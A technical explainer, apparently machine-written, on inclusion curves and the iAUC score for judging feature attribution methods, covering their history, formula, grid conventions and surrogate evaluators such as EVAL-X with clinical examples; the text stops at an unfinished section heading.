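# Inclusion curves and the area under them (iAUC) as a score for feature attribution methods

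## What is an inclusion curve for?

An inclusion curve is a graph for judging feature attribution methods, which score each feature of a single input (such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a medical note) for its influence on a machine-learning model's output. To draw the curve, an evaluator reveals the features a few percent at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records how likely the correct label becomes at each step. The area under the curve, or iAUC, summarizes the curve in one number, and higher is better. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) defined the score in this form in *Don't be fooled*, building on about eight years of similar tests.

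### One ranking, many explanations

Jethani and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict from a discharge note whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. They fed it segments of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a note contains "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" is short for patient, an attribution method might give the four words scores of 0.00, −0.08, 0.05 and 0.07 for the outcome "readmitted". These scores mean that "chest" and "pain" push the prediction towards readmission and "denies" pushes it away. The numbers are made up, but real output also has one number per feature, and together these numbers form an attribution vector.

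In this test, an explanation is the subset of features that remains when only the top n% by score are shown. At n = 25 the explanation is "pain", at n = 50 it is "chest pain", and at n = 75 it is "pt chest pain". The denial is included only at n = 100. One vector of scores therefore yields a series of explanations, each containing the one before. A 128-token segment has 128 non-empty explanations, and the inclusion curve scores the whole series. Someone who gives a clinician a note with highlighted words has picked just one of them, often with no particular reason for the cut-off.

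The toy note also gives a reason to test rankings. A clinician who saw only the top half of the ranking would read "chest pain", a complaint the patient did not have.

### The methods under test

The same few attribution methods appear often in work on iAUC. Several use gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes slightly.

| Method | How it scores features |
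|---|---|
| LIME | Hides random sets of features in one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them |
| SHAP | Estimates each feature's Shapley value, a fair share of the credit for the prediction |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at an inner layer of a convolutional network to make a coarse heatmap |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the real one |
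| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input |
| FastSHAP | Trains a second network to output Shapley value estimates in a single pass |
| REAL-X | Trains a second network to pick a small set of features that preserves the prediction |

These procedures often disagree. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, compared 12 attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), using 873,710 recordings. Correlations between heatmaps from different families of methods were uniformly low, even for the same model and the same ECG. A method that gives stable heatmaps isn't necessarily right, either. SmoothGrad gave the most consistent maps across retrained copies of a model, with a mean correlation of 0.82. But its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the researchers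 replaced all the model's learned weights with random ones, so part of that consistency doesn't come from what the model learned. Arends and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely check such methods beyond a few examples that "look right".

### Doing without a human benchmark

The obvious way to check a feature attribution method is to compare its results with features that people have marked as important, but this is slow and expensive. A clinician could underline the important words in a note, or an annotator could draw a box around the object in a photograph. Jethani and colleagues used 584 discharge summaries and 2,500 retinal photographs as test data, and an expert would have had to mark up every one.

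A human benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, which is a bigger problem than its cost. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. An attribution method that highlights the grass describes this model correctly, but it would score poorly against a hand-drawn outline of the cow.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of this with handwritten digits. Its method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the model's output score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share. For images of a 3, some of the highest shares landed on blank background, because the empty space at the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. When the researchers inverted the highest-scoring background pixels,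 the model's confidence in "3" fell quickly, and the image turned into an 8. Scoring the heatmap against an outline of the pen stroke would have counted those pixels as mistakes. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that a heatmap shows what the classifier relies on, which may not match human intuition.

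Comparing an attribution with human judgement can still help to show whether a model relies on evidence that a doctor would accept, provided the attribution is accurate, which the comparison cannot establish.

For some tasks, no human benchmark exists. Jethani, Puli and colleagues (2022), in *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography*, trained a neural network to detect undiagnosed diabetes from an ECG. They then gave 100 ECGs, half of them from patients with diabetes, to two cardiac electrophysiologists (specialists in heart rhythm), who rated the likelihood of diabetes from 1 to 5. The comparison used the area under a different curve, the receiver operating characteristic. This area is the chance that a random patient with diabetes gets a higher rating than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The specialists scored 0.58 and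 0.61, and a network that used only the ECG scored 0.82. The comparison is small, but the gap is wide. Specialists who can barely tell from an ECG which patients have diabetes can't be relied on to mark the part of the signal that indicates it.

Later work has used an attribution method to find candidates for that part of the signal. *Artificial intelligence identifies individuals with prediabetes using single-lead electrocardiograms* (2025) applied SHAP to a model for prediabetes and diabetes. The most influential features were taller R waves (the main spike of each heartbeat) in two of the twelve leads. This may well be correct, and a model restricted to the top 20 features did about as well as the full one. But the finding can't be an independent benchmark for SHAP, because SHAP produced it.

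Diabetes is not the only such case. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* (2025) describes a network trained on 1,243 conditions and reports that ECGs carry signs of some unexpected ones, including neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells. In many cases, according to the paper, the ECG changes that make detection possible are unclear. Linear models built on conventional ECG measurements could account for neutropenia and a few other conditions. The general problem remains, though, and a 2026 review, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, still names interpretability as probably the most frequent objection to such models.

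"Benchmark-free" means only that nobody has to mark where in the ECG the diabetes shows. An inclusion curve still needs a label for each patient, but labels are much easier to get than marked-up inputs. The diabetes label comes from a blood test, and the readmission label comes from hospital records. The curve also needs data that the model has not trained on, and an evaluating model that can make sensible predictions from a note with 90% of its words missing. An ordinary model never learned to do this, so Jethani and colleagues train a separate one, called a surrogate evaluator, on inputs with features masked at random. If the evaluator is poor, the scores will be poor too, even for a good attribution method.

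### Four quantities

The log-likelihood of a label is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives it. If the model gives readmission a probability of 0.8 and the patient does return, the log-likelihood is ln 0.8, or −0.22. A perfect prediction, with a probability of 1, scores 0. Lower scores are worse, and there is no lower limit. A probability of 0.01 for what happened scores −4.61. The height of an inclusion curve at any n is the mean log-likelihood over the test set.

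Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. An 80/20 forecast has an entropy of 0.50, a 50/50 forecast has 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes, and a completely certain forecast has 0. If 80% of a group of patients return and the model gives every patient in the group an 80% chance of returning, its mean log-likelihood over the group is −0.50, the entropy with its sign reversed.

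Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the full note supports an 80/20 forecast, while the top 10% of its words support only 50/50. The divergence of the second from the first is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. This is the average log-likelihood lost by predicting from the fragment if the full note gives the right odds. The order matters, because swapping the two forecasts gives 0.22.

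The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the version for model predictions. A feature's Shapley value is calculated by adding the feature to every subset of the other features, recording how much the prediction changes each time, averaging the changes within each subset size, and then averaging across sizes. Suppose "denies" and "chest pain" are the only two features, and the predicted chance of readmission is 0.50 with neither visible, 0.50 with "denies" alone, 0.70 with "chest pain" alone and 0.54 with both. Adding "denies" to nothing changes the prediction by 0, and adding it to "chest pain" changes it by −0.16, so its Shapley value is −0.08. The same calculation gives 0.12 for "chest pain". The two values add up to 0.04, which is the difference between the prediction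 with both features and the prediction with neither. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so in practice methods such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### From flipped pixels to iAUC

Tests of this kind either reveal or remove features, starting with the top-ranked ones. If the ranking is good, revealing features (an inclusion test) makes the model's performance rise early, and removing them (an exclusion test) makes it fall early.

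Exclusion tests came before inclusion tests. The digit experiment by Bach and colleagues was part of a wider pixel-flipping test, in which they inverted pixels in order of their scores and tracked the prediction. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first quickly lowered the prediction for the correct digit, while flipping pixels with scores near zero hardly lowered it. Inverting a pixel works for black-and-white digits but makes little sense for photographs, so Samek and colleagues replaced small square patches with random values, removing about 16% of each image in 100 steps. They averaged the drop in the model's output into a single number, a precursor of iAUC. They also used a random ordering of patches as a baseline, and on one of three image collections, heatmaps from plain gradients did worse than this baseline.

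Leila Arras and co-workers applied the idea to text, first to document classification in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) and *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016). In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences from film reviews and tracked the classifier's accuracy. In sentences the model had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scored words first, and accuracy fell fastest when LRP supplied the scores. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scored words first to see whether the prediction would become correct. LRP again had the largest effect, and deletion by gradient scores did worse than random deletion. Later authors cite this work as a source of the inclusion curve, although it only deletes words.

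Petsiuk and colleagues paired the two directions in 2018. Their deletion curve plots the probability of a class as important pixels are removed. Their insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred image and plots the same probability as those pixels are restored. They summarised each curve by the area under it, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. They argued that leaving people out of the evaluation made it reflect the classifier more faithfully.

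The FastSHAP paper turned these into an Inclusion AUC and an Exclusion AUC, and replaced blurring with an evaluation model trained on partial inputs. At each step, Jethani and colleagues measured how often the evaluation model's top class matched the label the original model gave the full image. This accuracy measure needs no human labels, but it is coarse. If revealing a feature raises the matching class's probability from 0.51 to 0.99, accuracy doesn't change, because that class already ranked first.

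For the 2023 iAUC, Jethani and colleagues switched to scoring the evaluator's predictions against the true label and replaced accuracy with log-likelihood. The same rise in the true label's predicted probability, from 0.51 to 0.99, now increases the score from −0.67 to −0.01.

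## How is the curve built, and what does the area under it measure?

Jethani and colleagues build an inclusion curve in seven steps:

1. Run the attribution method on an input with d features, which gives d scores.
2. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Choose a percentage n and keep the top nd/100 features, rounding up to a whole number.
4. Replace every other feature with a mask value that never occurs in real data.
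5. Pass the masked input to the surrogate evaluator and take the log-likelihood of the true label.
6. Average these log-likelihoods over the test set to get the height of the curve at n.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for other values of n between 0 and 100.

The same evaluator serves for every n and every attribution method.

The definition of a feature depends on the data. For methods that remove parts of the input, the researchers cut each ten-second ECG into 125 segments of 0.08 seconds and each retinal photograph into 289 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. In the discharge notes, each of the 128 tokens is a feature. At n = 10, the evaluator receives 13 ECG segments, 29 squares or 13 tokens.

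The sorting step ranks features by signed score, so "denies" in "pt denies chest pain" comes last because its score is negative. Some related tests rank features by absolute value instead, including those in *WeightedSHAP* (2022) and *Doctor XAvIer* (Ngai and Rudzicz, 2022), a paper on a system that diagnoses patients from their conversations with doctors. That order puts "denies" first, because it moves the prediction most. Both orders are reasonable, but they give different curves for the same attribution vector.

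Building the curve also requires a rule for which region to reveal first when scores are tied. Grad-CAM, for example, sets all negative values in its heatmap to zero, so many regions can share the lowest score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) breaks ties by a fixed rule, which at least makes the result repeatable.

### The formula

The 2023 definition of the area is:

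```
iAUC = E_n E_(x,y) [ log p_surr( y | m(x, top_n(e(x, y))) ) ]
```

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | An input and its true label, drawn from the data (in practice, the test set) |
| e(x, y) | The attribution vector, with one score per feature; y appears because some methods need to know which class to explain |
| top_n | A list of d ones and zeros, with a one for each feature in the top n% |
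| m | The masking function, which keeps features marked one and masks those marked zero |
| p_surr( y given … ) | The probability that the surrogate evaluator gives to the true label after seeing the masked input |
| log | The natural logarithm |
| E_(x,y) | The average over inputs and their labels |
| E_n | The average over n, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely |

Formally, top_n picks the set of features with the largest total score among all sets of the required size. Because the size is fixed, top_n includes features with negative scores once the positive ones run out.

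The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, so the curve has a width of 1 and the area under it equals its average height. Averaging the curves of all patients and then taking the area gives the same result as taking each patient's area and averaging those.

### What the heights mean

At the left end, where n = 0, the input contains only mask values. Every input is then the same, so the evaluator's best prediction for each label is that label's frequency in the data. If the evaluator has learned these frequencies and the test set has the same mix, the curve's height is minus the entropy of the labels. For two equally common labels, as in the discharge notes, that is −0.693. In the ECG data, only 7.75% of recordings show the target condition, a conduction fault called right bundle branch block, so the left end should be near −0.27. A fully masked ECG is easier to classify than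 a fully masked note because "no block" is correct for over 92% of recordings.

The retinal photographs are an exception. They fall into five grades of diabetic eye disease, and Jethani and colleagues gave the test set equal numbers of each, so the label entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. But in the full collection, 73.5% of the photographs are normal and 2% have the most severe grade. An evaluator that learned those frequencies would predict them for a blank image, and its mean log-likelihood on the balanced test set would be about −2.49 instead of −1.61.

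At the right end, where n = 100, the evaluator receives every feature, and the curve's height is the evaluator's performance on full inputs. Rankings make no difference at either end, so the curves for all methods tested with the same evaluator on the same data share both endpoints and can differ only in between. With a perfect evaluator, the vertical distance between the endpoints is the mutual information between input and label, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label.

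The curve can fall at some steps. If a patient did return to hospital, revealing "denies" lowers the predicted chance of readmission and therefore the log-likelihood. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that curves from exclusion tests vary widely in shape even for handwritten digits. They give this as a reason for reducing curves to a single number, since nobody can compare thousands of irregular plots by eye.

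The exponential of the iAUC is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the evaluator gives to the true labels, over all inputs and all values of n. An iAUC of −0.358 corresponds to a mean probability of 0.70, and −0.693 to 0.50.

A few confident mistakes can sharply lower a geometric mean. Suppose that at some n the evaluator gives the true label a probability of 0.9 for nine patients and 0.001 for a tenth. The ordinary mean of these probabilities is 0.81, but the mean log-likelihood is −0.79, which is worse than predicting 50/50 for all ten. A low point on the curve may therefore come from a few patients for whom the top-ranked features led the evaluator to a confident but wrong prediction.

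### Only the order of the scores counts

The scores affect the curve only through the sorting step. If "pain", "chest", "pt" and "denies" had scores of 700, 5, 4 and −1 instead of 0.07, 0.05, 0.00 and −0.08, the iAUC would be the same.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed this for the insertion and deletion areas of Petsiuk and colleagues, which also depend only on order. They took a heatmap of a bird photograph and stretched its scores in different ways without changing their order. The heat covered much of the picture in some versions and only a small spot in others. All the versions had the same insertion and deletion areas, although they would give a viewer quite different ideas of what the model used.

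The sizes of the scores may mean little. Gomez and colleagues tested whether the scores correlate with the change in the model's output as regions of the image are hidden or revealed in order of score. For five attribution methods on one network, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.57 when they hid regions, but between −0.12 and −0.04 when they revealed them. A good iAUC doesn't justify treating a feature with a score of 0.08 as twice as important as one with a score of 0.04.

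### Areas from different datasets

An iAUC has no fixed scale, because the two ends of the curve depend on the data and the evaluator. The highest areas that Jethani and colleagues report are −0.068 for ECGs, −1.400 for retinal photographs and −0.614 for discharge notes, or 0.93, 0.25 and 0.54 as probabilities. The retinal result is the lowest of the three but improves the most on a blank input. A blank retinal photograph would give only about 0.08, so the best ranking roughly triples the probability of the true label. The ECG result improves on a blank input by about 23%, and the notes result by about 8%.

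One remedy is to rescale the average height so that the curve's left end counts as 0% and its right end as 100%. This makes scores more comparable across datasets and models, but not fully, because some models spread their evidence over more features than others. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows the problem with two toy models that each add up four features. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Both models output 1.0 when all four are present.

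Their calculation removes features, but for additive models, revealing them gives the same numbers. With the correct ranking, the evenly spread model's outputs are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The concentrated model's outputs are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90, so it scores 0.15 higher even though both rankings are perfect. The worst possible rankings average 0.50 and 0.35, respectively. A score of 0.75 is therefore the best possible on the evenly spread model but middling on the concentrated one.

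Edin and colleagues found the same thing in real language models. On one dataset, the best attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order of the features, which is infeasible for 128 tokens. For longer texts, they use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

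A random ranking is a baseline that takes less compute. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) computes the area for random rankings as well as real ones in a related removal test. For iAUC, a random ranking would show how much of the area comes from seeing more of the input. Such baselines aren't needed when several methods are compared using the same evaluator and test set, which is the comparison iAUC was designed for.

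### An example with four features

Suppose an input has four features and the label is one of two equally common outcomes. Three attribution methods, A, B and C, give these made-up curves:

| Features shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 25% | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| 75% | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 100% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
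| **Area (trapezoid rule)** | **−0.358** | **−0.455** | **−0.358** |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips. When the gaps are equal, the two end points count at half weight and the others at full weight. For A, the sum is 0.25 × (−0.347 − 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.26 − 0.125), or −0.358.

B is clearly worst. It is behind A at every point where they differ, so it would score lower on any sensible average. A and C tie on area, but their curves cross, which shows that the better choice depends on how many features are revealed. With one feature showing, the evaluator gives the true label a typical probability of 0.72 under C and 0.67 under A. With three showing, it is 0.73 under C and 0.77 under A. C is the better choice for someone who plans to highlight a quarter of each note, and A is better for someone who plans to hide only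 the least useful quarter.

Averaging over patients also hides differences between them. A's height of −0.40 at 25% could mean that the true label gets a probability of 0.67 for every patient, or 0.90 for half the patients and 0.50 for the other half. In the second case, the top feature is very informative for some patients and useless for the rest.

Jethani and colleagues recommend judging a method by the curve itself, checking how much of the model's performance the top features recover at the percentage of features one needs. In the example, the curves rise by 0.443 from left to right. With one feature, C recovers 82% of that rise, A 66% and B 21%. The researchers also warn that, because iAUC averages over many set sizes, the top k features of a high-scoring ranking are not necessarily the most predictive set of that size.

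### Does the empty input count?

Read literally, the formula gives a different answer from the trapezoid rule. With four features, any n above 0 and up to 25 rounds up to one feature, any n above 25 and up to 50 rounds up to two, and so on. The empty input appears only at n = 0, so it has no weight in the average. The formula therefore averages the heights for one, two, three and four features. A and C then score −0.303, and B scores −0.400.

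Conventions for computing the area vary between papers. Møller and colleagues define their insertion area as the plain average over one to d features, leaving out the empty input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the conventions of several older scores. The insertion score of Petsiuk and colleagues uses the trapezoid rule and includes the fully blurred image. The removal score of Samek and colleagues is a plain average that counts the starting image at full weight. Applied to A, that last convention gives −0.381, so the same curve can have an area of −0.303, −0.358 or −0.381, depending on a detail that readers may not notice.

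Within a single comparison, methods rank the same under the literal formula and an evenly spaced trapezoid rule. The two results differ by the curve's rise from left to right divided by 2d, which is 0.443/8, or 0.055, in the example. Every method has the same end points, so every score shifts by the same amount. The shift shrinks as the number of features grows, and with 128 tokens and the same end points it would be less than 0.002.

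### The 13-point grid

Computing the curve at every possible size for 2,500 retinal photographs with 289 squares each would take more than 700,000 runs of the evaluator per attribution method. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that small steps take more computing time, while large steps give coarse curves that are hard to compare. Jethani and colleagues used 13 values of n, spaced closely near the ends of the range and widely in the middle, and estimated the area with the trapezoid rule. This reduces the number of runs to 32,500.

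Shanklin and colleagues treat scores of this kind as weighted averages over the top-ranked sets of features, with weights that are the same for every explanation. Under the trapezoid rule, the weight of a point is half the distance between its two neighbours, or half the distance to its only neighbour if it is an end point. For the 13-point grid the weights are:

| Values of n | Weight of each |
|---|---|
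| 0 and 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 and 99 | 2.5% |
| 5 and 95 | 4.5% |
| 10 and 90 | 5% |
| 15 and 85 | 7.5% |
| 25 and 75 | 17.5% |
| 50 | 25% |

The points at 25, 50 and 75% together carry 60% of the weight. Raising the curve by 0.10 at n = 50 increases the area by 0.025, while the same change at n = 1 increases it by 0.0025. The empty input, which had an eighth of the weight in the four-feature example, has almost none here.

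Much of this follows from the definition. If every n counts equally, sizes between 20% and 80% must carry 60% of the weight in the average, however many points one measures. But the grid covers that whole range with just three measurements. Between 25% and 50%, the curve could rise at once and then level off, or stay flat and rise at the end, and the trapezoid rule would draw the same straight line. If the curve rises by 0.10 over that interval without ever falling, the error in the area can be as large as 0.0125. All methods share the grid, so their errors partly cancel when the methods are compared, but only if their curves bend in similar ways. This could matter for the discharge notes, where the published areas of all the methods lie within about 0.02 of each other.

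Rounding up also distorts the area when there are few features. On the four-feature input, n = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 25 all reveal one feature, so the height for one feature gets 37% of the weight, while the height for three features gets only 17.5%. On this grid, A has an area of −0.322 and C has an area of −0.310, so they no longer tie. The distortion is slight with 125 or more features. At n = 1, for instance, the evaluator sees two tokens of a 125-token note, or 1.6% of it.

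Choosing subset sizes at random would avoid the fixed gaps. Møller and colleagues estimate the area by drawing a few sizes, all equally likely, and averaging the curve's heights there. They prove that the estimate is right on average and bound its error, which shrinks with more sizes and flatter curves. The estimate can be rough for a single input. If the heights along a curve have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 13 random sizes out of 128 give a typical error of about 0.026. Drawing new sizes for each of the 584 discharge summaries would reduce the typical error of the overall average to about 0.001.

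The score emphasizes mid-sized explanations because it counts every n equally, so neither a finer grid nor random sizes would change that emphasis. People often want short explanations, such as a few highlighted phrases in a long note, but on the 13-point grid the measurements up to n = 10 together make up 12.5% of the score, half as much as the single point at n = 50. Some related scores stop early for this reason. Ngai and Rudzicz measure the area only over the first 20% of features, based on the rule of thumb that about 80% of an outcome comes from 20% of its causes, though they call the cut-off an estimate. The same cut-off would work for an inclusion curve, and it would suit someone who knows that nobody will read more than a fifth of the note.

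## How can a model be tested on inputs with most features missing?

At n = 10, the inclusion curve for a discharge note uses the readmission model's prediction from only 13 of the note's 128 tokens, but the model was trained on whole notes. Its prediction may change because the missing tokens held evidence, or because the model wasn't trained on notes with so many gaps. An inclusion curve should measure only the effect of losing evidence.

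Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that a model's output on such inputs is unpredictable. The problem also affects some of the attribution methods under test, such as LIME and SHAP, which query the original model on inputs with missing features. Jethani and colleagues warn that this can distort the attributions and make them easier to manipulate.

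### What to put in the gaps

Most networks expect an input of fixed size, so a tester has to put something in place of the hidden features. Each of the usual choices has a drawback:

| Filling | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Leave flat patches with hard edges, and zero may be a real value |
| Blur | Keeps coarse shapes and colours, so some of the hidden evidence stays visible |
| Random noise | Adds texture that real inputs don't have |
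| Values from other inputs | Look realistic one by one but may not fit together |

How much harm the filled-in values do depends on the data. In an ECG, a long run of zeros can look like a pause between heartbeats, which is itself a medical finding. In a discharge note, words borrowed from other notes can produce a sentence that no doctor would write. Borrowing values also takes more computing, because the tester has to average the model's output over many draws.

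A better way to fill in the missing features can make the input look less strange, but the model still hasn't learned to predict from partial inputs. The alternative is to train a model on partial inputs.

### Retraining for every ranking

In 2019, Sara Hooker and co-workers retrained models on masked inputs, using a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A tester computes attributions for all the training and test inputs, masks the same percentage of top-ranked features in each, trains a new model on the masked training inputs, and measures its performance on the masked test inputs. The test inputs then have the same kind of gaps as the inputs the new model was trained on. ROAR is an exclusion test, but the same procedure would work for inclusion.

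Training takes a lot of computation, since every attribution method needs a new model at every percentage. The 13-point grid has 11 points between its two ends, so comparing ten methods would require 110 models. For the retinal photographs, training one surrogate took Jethani and colleagues 22 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 110 models would take about 100 days.

ROAR also needs attributions for the training set, while a surrogate evaluator needs them only for the test set. SHAP took about 2.6 minutes per retinal photograph, which comes to another 63 days for the roughly 35,500 photographs in the training set.

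Another weakness of retraining is that the new model can learn to predict the label from the pattern of missing features. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proves that ROAR can give its best possible score to an explanation that exploits such a pattern.

### One evaluator for every ranking

The 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, which replaces all these models with a single evaluator. Each training step has four parts:

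1. Take a batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Toss a fair coin for every feature of every input, and mask the features that come up tails.
3. Compute the probability that the network gives to each true label after receiving the masked input.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the mean logarithm of these probabilities.

As a formula, training looks for the network q that achieves this:

```
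maximise  E_(x,y) E_r [ log q( y | m(x, r) ) ]
```

Here r is the list of coin tosses, with a one for each feature kept and a zero for each feature masked, and m is the masking function from the iAUC formula.

With perfect training, q gives the true distribution of the label given whatever features are visible. The coin tosses don't depend on the input or the label, so the average over r is a plain average over all 2^d subsets of the d features, and each subset contributes the mean log-likelihood of predictions from those features alone. If the mask value never occurs in real data, the masked input shows which features are missing, and a flexible enough network can treat every subset as a separate prediction problem and do as well as possible on each. The best prediction is the true label distribution given the visible features, because any other prediction lowers the mean log-likelihood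 by the average KL divergence between the true distribution and that prediction.

Suppose the evaluator receives only the words "chest pain", and half of the notes that contain them also contain "denies". Of the patients whose notes include "denies", 54% return to hospital, compared with 86% of the others, so 70% return overall. The evaluator's input is the same for both groups. If it predicts 0.70 for everyone, its mean log-likelihood is −0.611. Predicting 0.86 would give −0.695, and predicting 0.54 would give −0.664. Training therefore pushes its prediction towards 0.70, the correct probability given only those two words.

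For the 2023 iAUC, Jethani and colleagues write the objective as a KL divergence:

```
minimise  E_x E_s [ KL( F(y | x) || p_surr( y | m(x, s) ) ) ]
```

F(y | x) is the true distribution of the label given the full input, and s is a random subset of features. F is unknown, but every label in the training data is a draw from it. For given data, the divergence equals the negative mean log-likelihood plus a constant, so minimizing the divergence and maximizing the likelihood give the same solution. In the example, the divergence can't reach zero because the model has to make the same prediction for patients with a 54% risk and patients with an 86% risk. The best single prediction is again 70%.

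The researchers filled gaps in images and ECGs with zeros, and gaps in notes with the language model's own mask marker. Zero is a possible ECG voltage, so using it as the ECG mask value breaks the requirement that the mask value never occur in the data. The effect is probably small, because each ECG segment holds eight measurements, and eight exact zeros in a row should be rare in a real recording.

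### Who can adapt to whom?

EVAL-X never receives an attribution during training. Coin tosses determine which features are masked, so the pattern of missing features carries no information about the label that the network could learn. A ROAR model trains on inputs where an attribution method chose the missing features based on the input, so it can learn any link between which features are missing and the label.

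An attribution method can still adapt to the surrogate used to evaluate it. SHAP-S is a version of SHAP that queries a surrogate instead of filling in missing features with a fixed value. If the same surrogate is also the evaluator, SHAP-S may favour features to which that network gives too much weight. In the FastSHAP experiments, Jethani and colleagues trained two networks, one for computing attributions and one for evaluating them. The 2023 paper uses the same symbol for both, which suggests that they were the same network.

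The published scores don't show how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, replacing zeros with a surrogate raised SHAP's accuracy-based inclusion area from 0.78 to 0.86. The surrogate may have produced better attributions, or just attributions that suited a similarly trained evaluator. On the three clinical datasets of 2023, SHAP and SHAP-S had nearly the same iAUC, with SHAP slightly ahead on retinal photographs, so any unfair advantage SHAP-S had there was too small to show in the scores.

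### How accurate is the evaluator?

The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. To see how EVAL-X does without them, Jethani and colleagues used three artificial datasets with 11 features each. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, few enough to train a separate model for every one. The researchers then evaluated four methods that train a network to select features, once with EVAL-X and once with the 2,048 models. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic, where guessing scores 0.5. The results for the dataset with the largest differences were:

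| Method | EVAL-X | Separate models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.024 |
| BASE-X | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.011 |
| L2X | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.017 |
| INVASE | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.027 |

On the other two datasets, no difference exceeded 0.005. The researchers conclude that EVAL-X slightly underestimates performance but preserves the trend among methods. That is mostly right, although L2X and INVASE swap places in the table. The error also varies from 0.011 to 0.027, so it doesn't fully cancel when the same evaluator scores every method.

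This was an easy test because one pass through 10,000 training inputs covers each of the 2,048 subsets about five times. A 128-token note has about 3 × 10^38 subsets, and almost none of them will appear in training, so the evaluator has to generalize from the few that do. Nobody can train a separate model for every subset to check the result, but it is possible to spot-check the evaluator by training a dedicated model on a handful of token positions alone and comparing its log-likelihood with the evaluator's.

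For the clinical data, Jethani and colleagues report a different check. They compared the AUROC of the original model and the surrogate on complete inputs:

| Data | Original model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Discharge notes | 0.775 | 0.774 |

Training on masked inputs evidently did little harm to predictions on full inputs. But full inputs affect only the right end of the curve, which has 0.5% of the weight on the 13-point grid. A network could match the original model on full notes and still be badly wrong on 13 tokens, because a full note may contain several strong clues and a fragment only a weak one.

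AUROC, like accuracy, does not measure the size of the probabilities, but the log-likelihood depends on it. An evaluator that assigns a readmission probability of 0.6 to every patient who returns and 0.4 to every other patient has an AUROC of 1 and a mean log-likelihood of −0.51. One that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 instead has the same AUROC, but its mean log-likelihood is −0.01. Two evaluators with the same AUROC can therefore produce very different inclusion curves.

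The curves provide some evidence of the evaluator's accuracy. If an attribution method chooses features without access to the true label, hiding the rest can't add information about that label. With a perfect evaluator, the method's curve could never rise above its height at n = 100, apart from chance variation in the test set. Jethani and colleagues tested two such methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which are variants of SHAP and FastSHAP that don't depend on a class. SHAP-KL's curve rose slightly above the limit on discharge notes, and FastSHAP-KL's did so on retinal photographs. The researchers attribute the excess to evaluator error and suggest that the network may find smaller subsets easier to learn. The excess was small, but this check detects only errors large enough to push a curve over the limit. If the correct height at n = 25 is well below the limit, the evaluator could overestimate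 it without pushing the curve over.

### The masks that training leaves out

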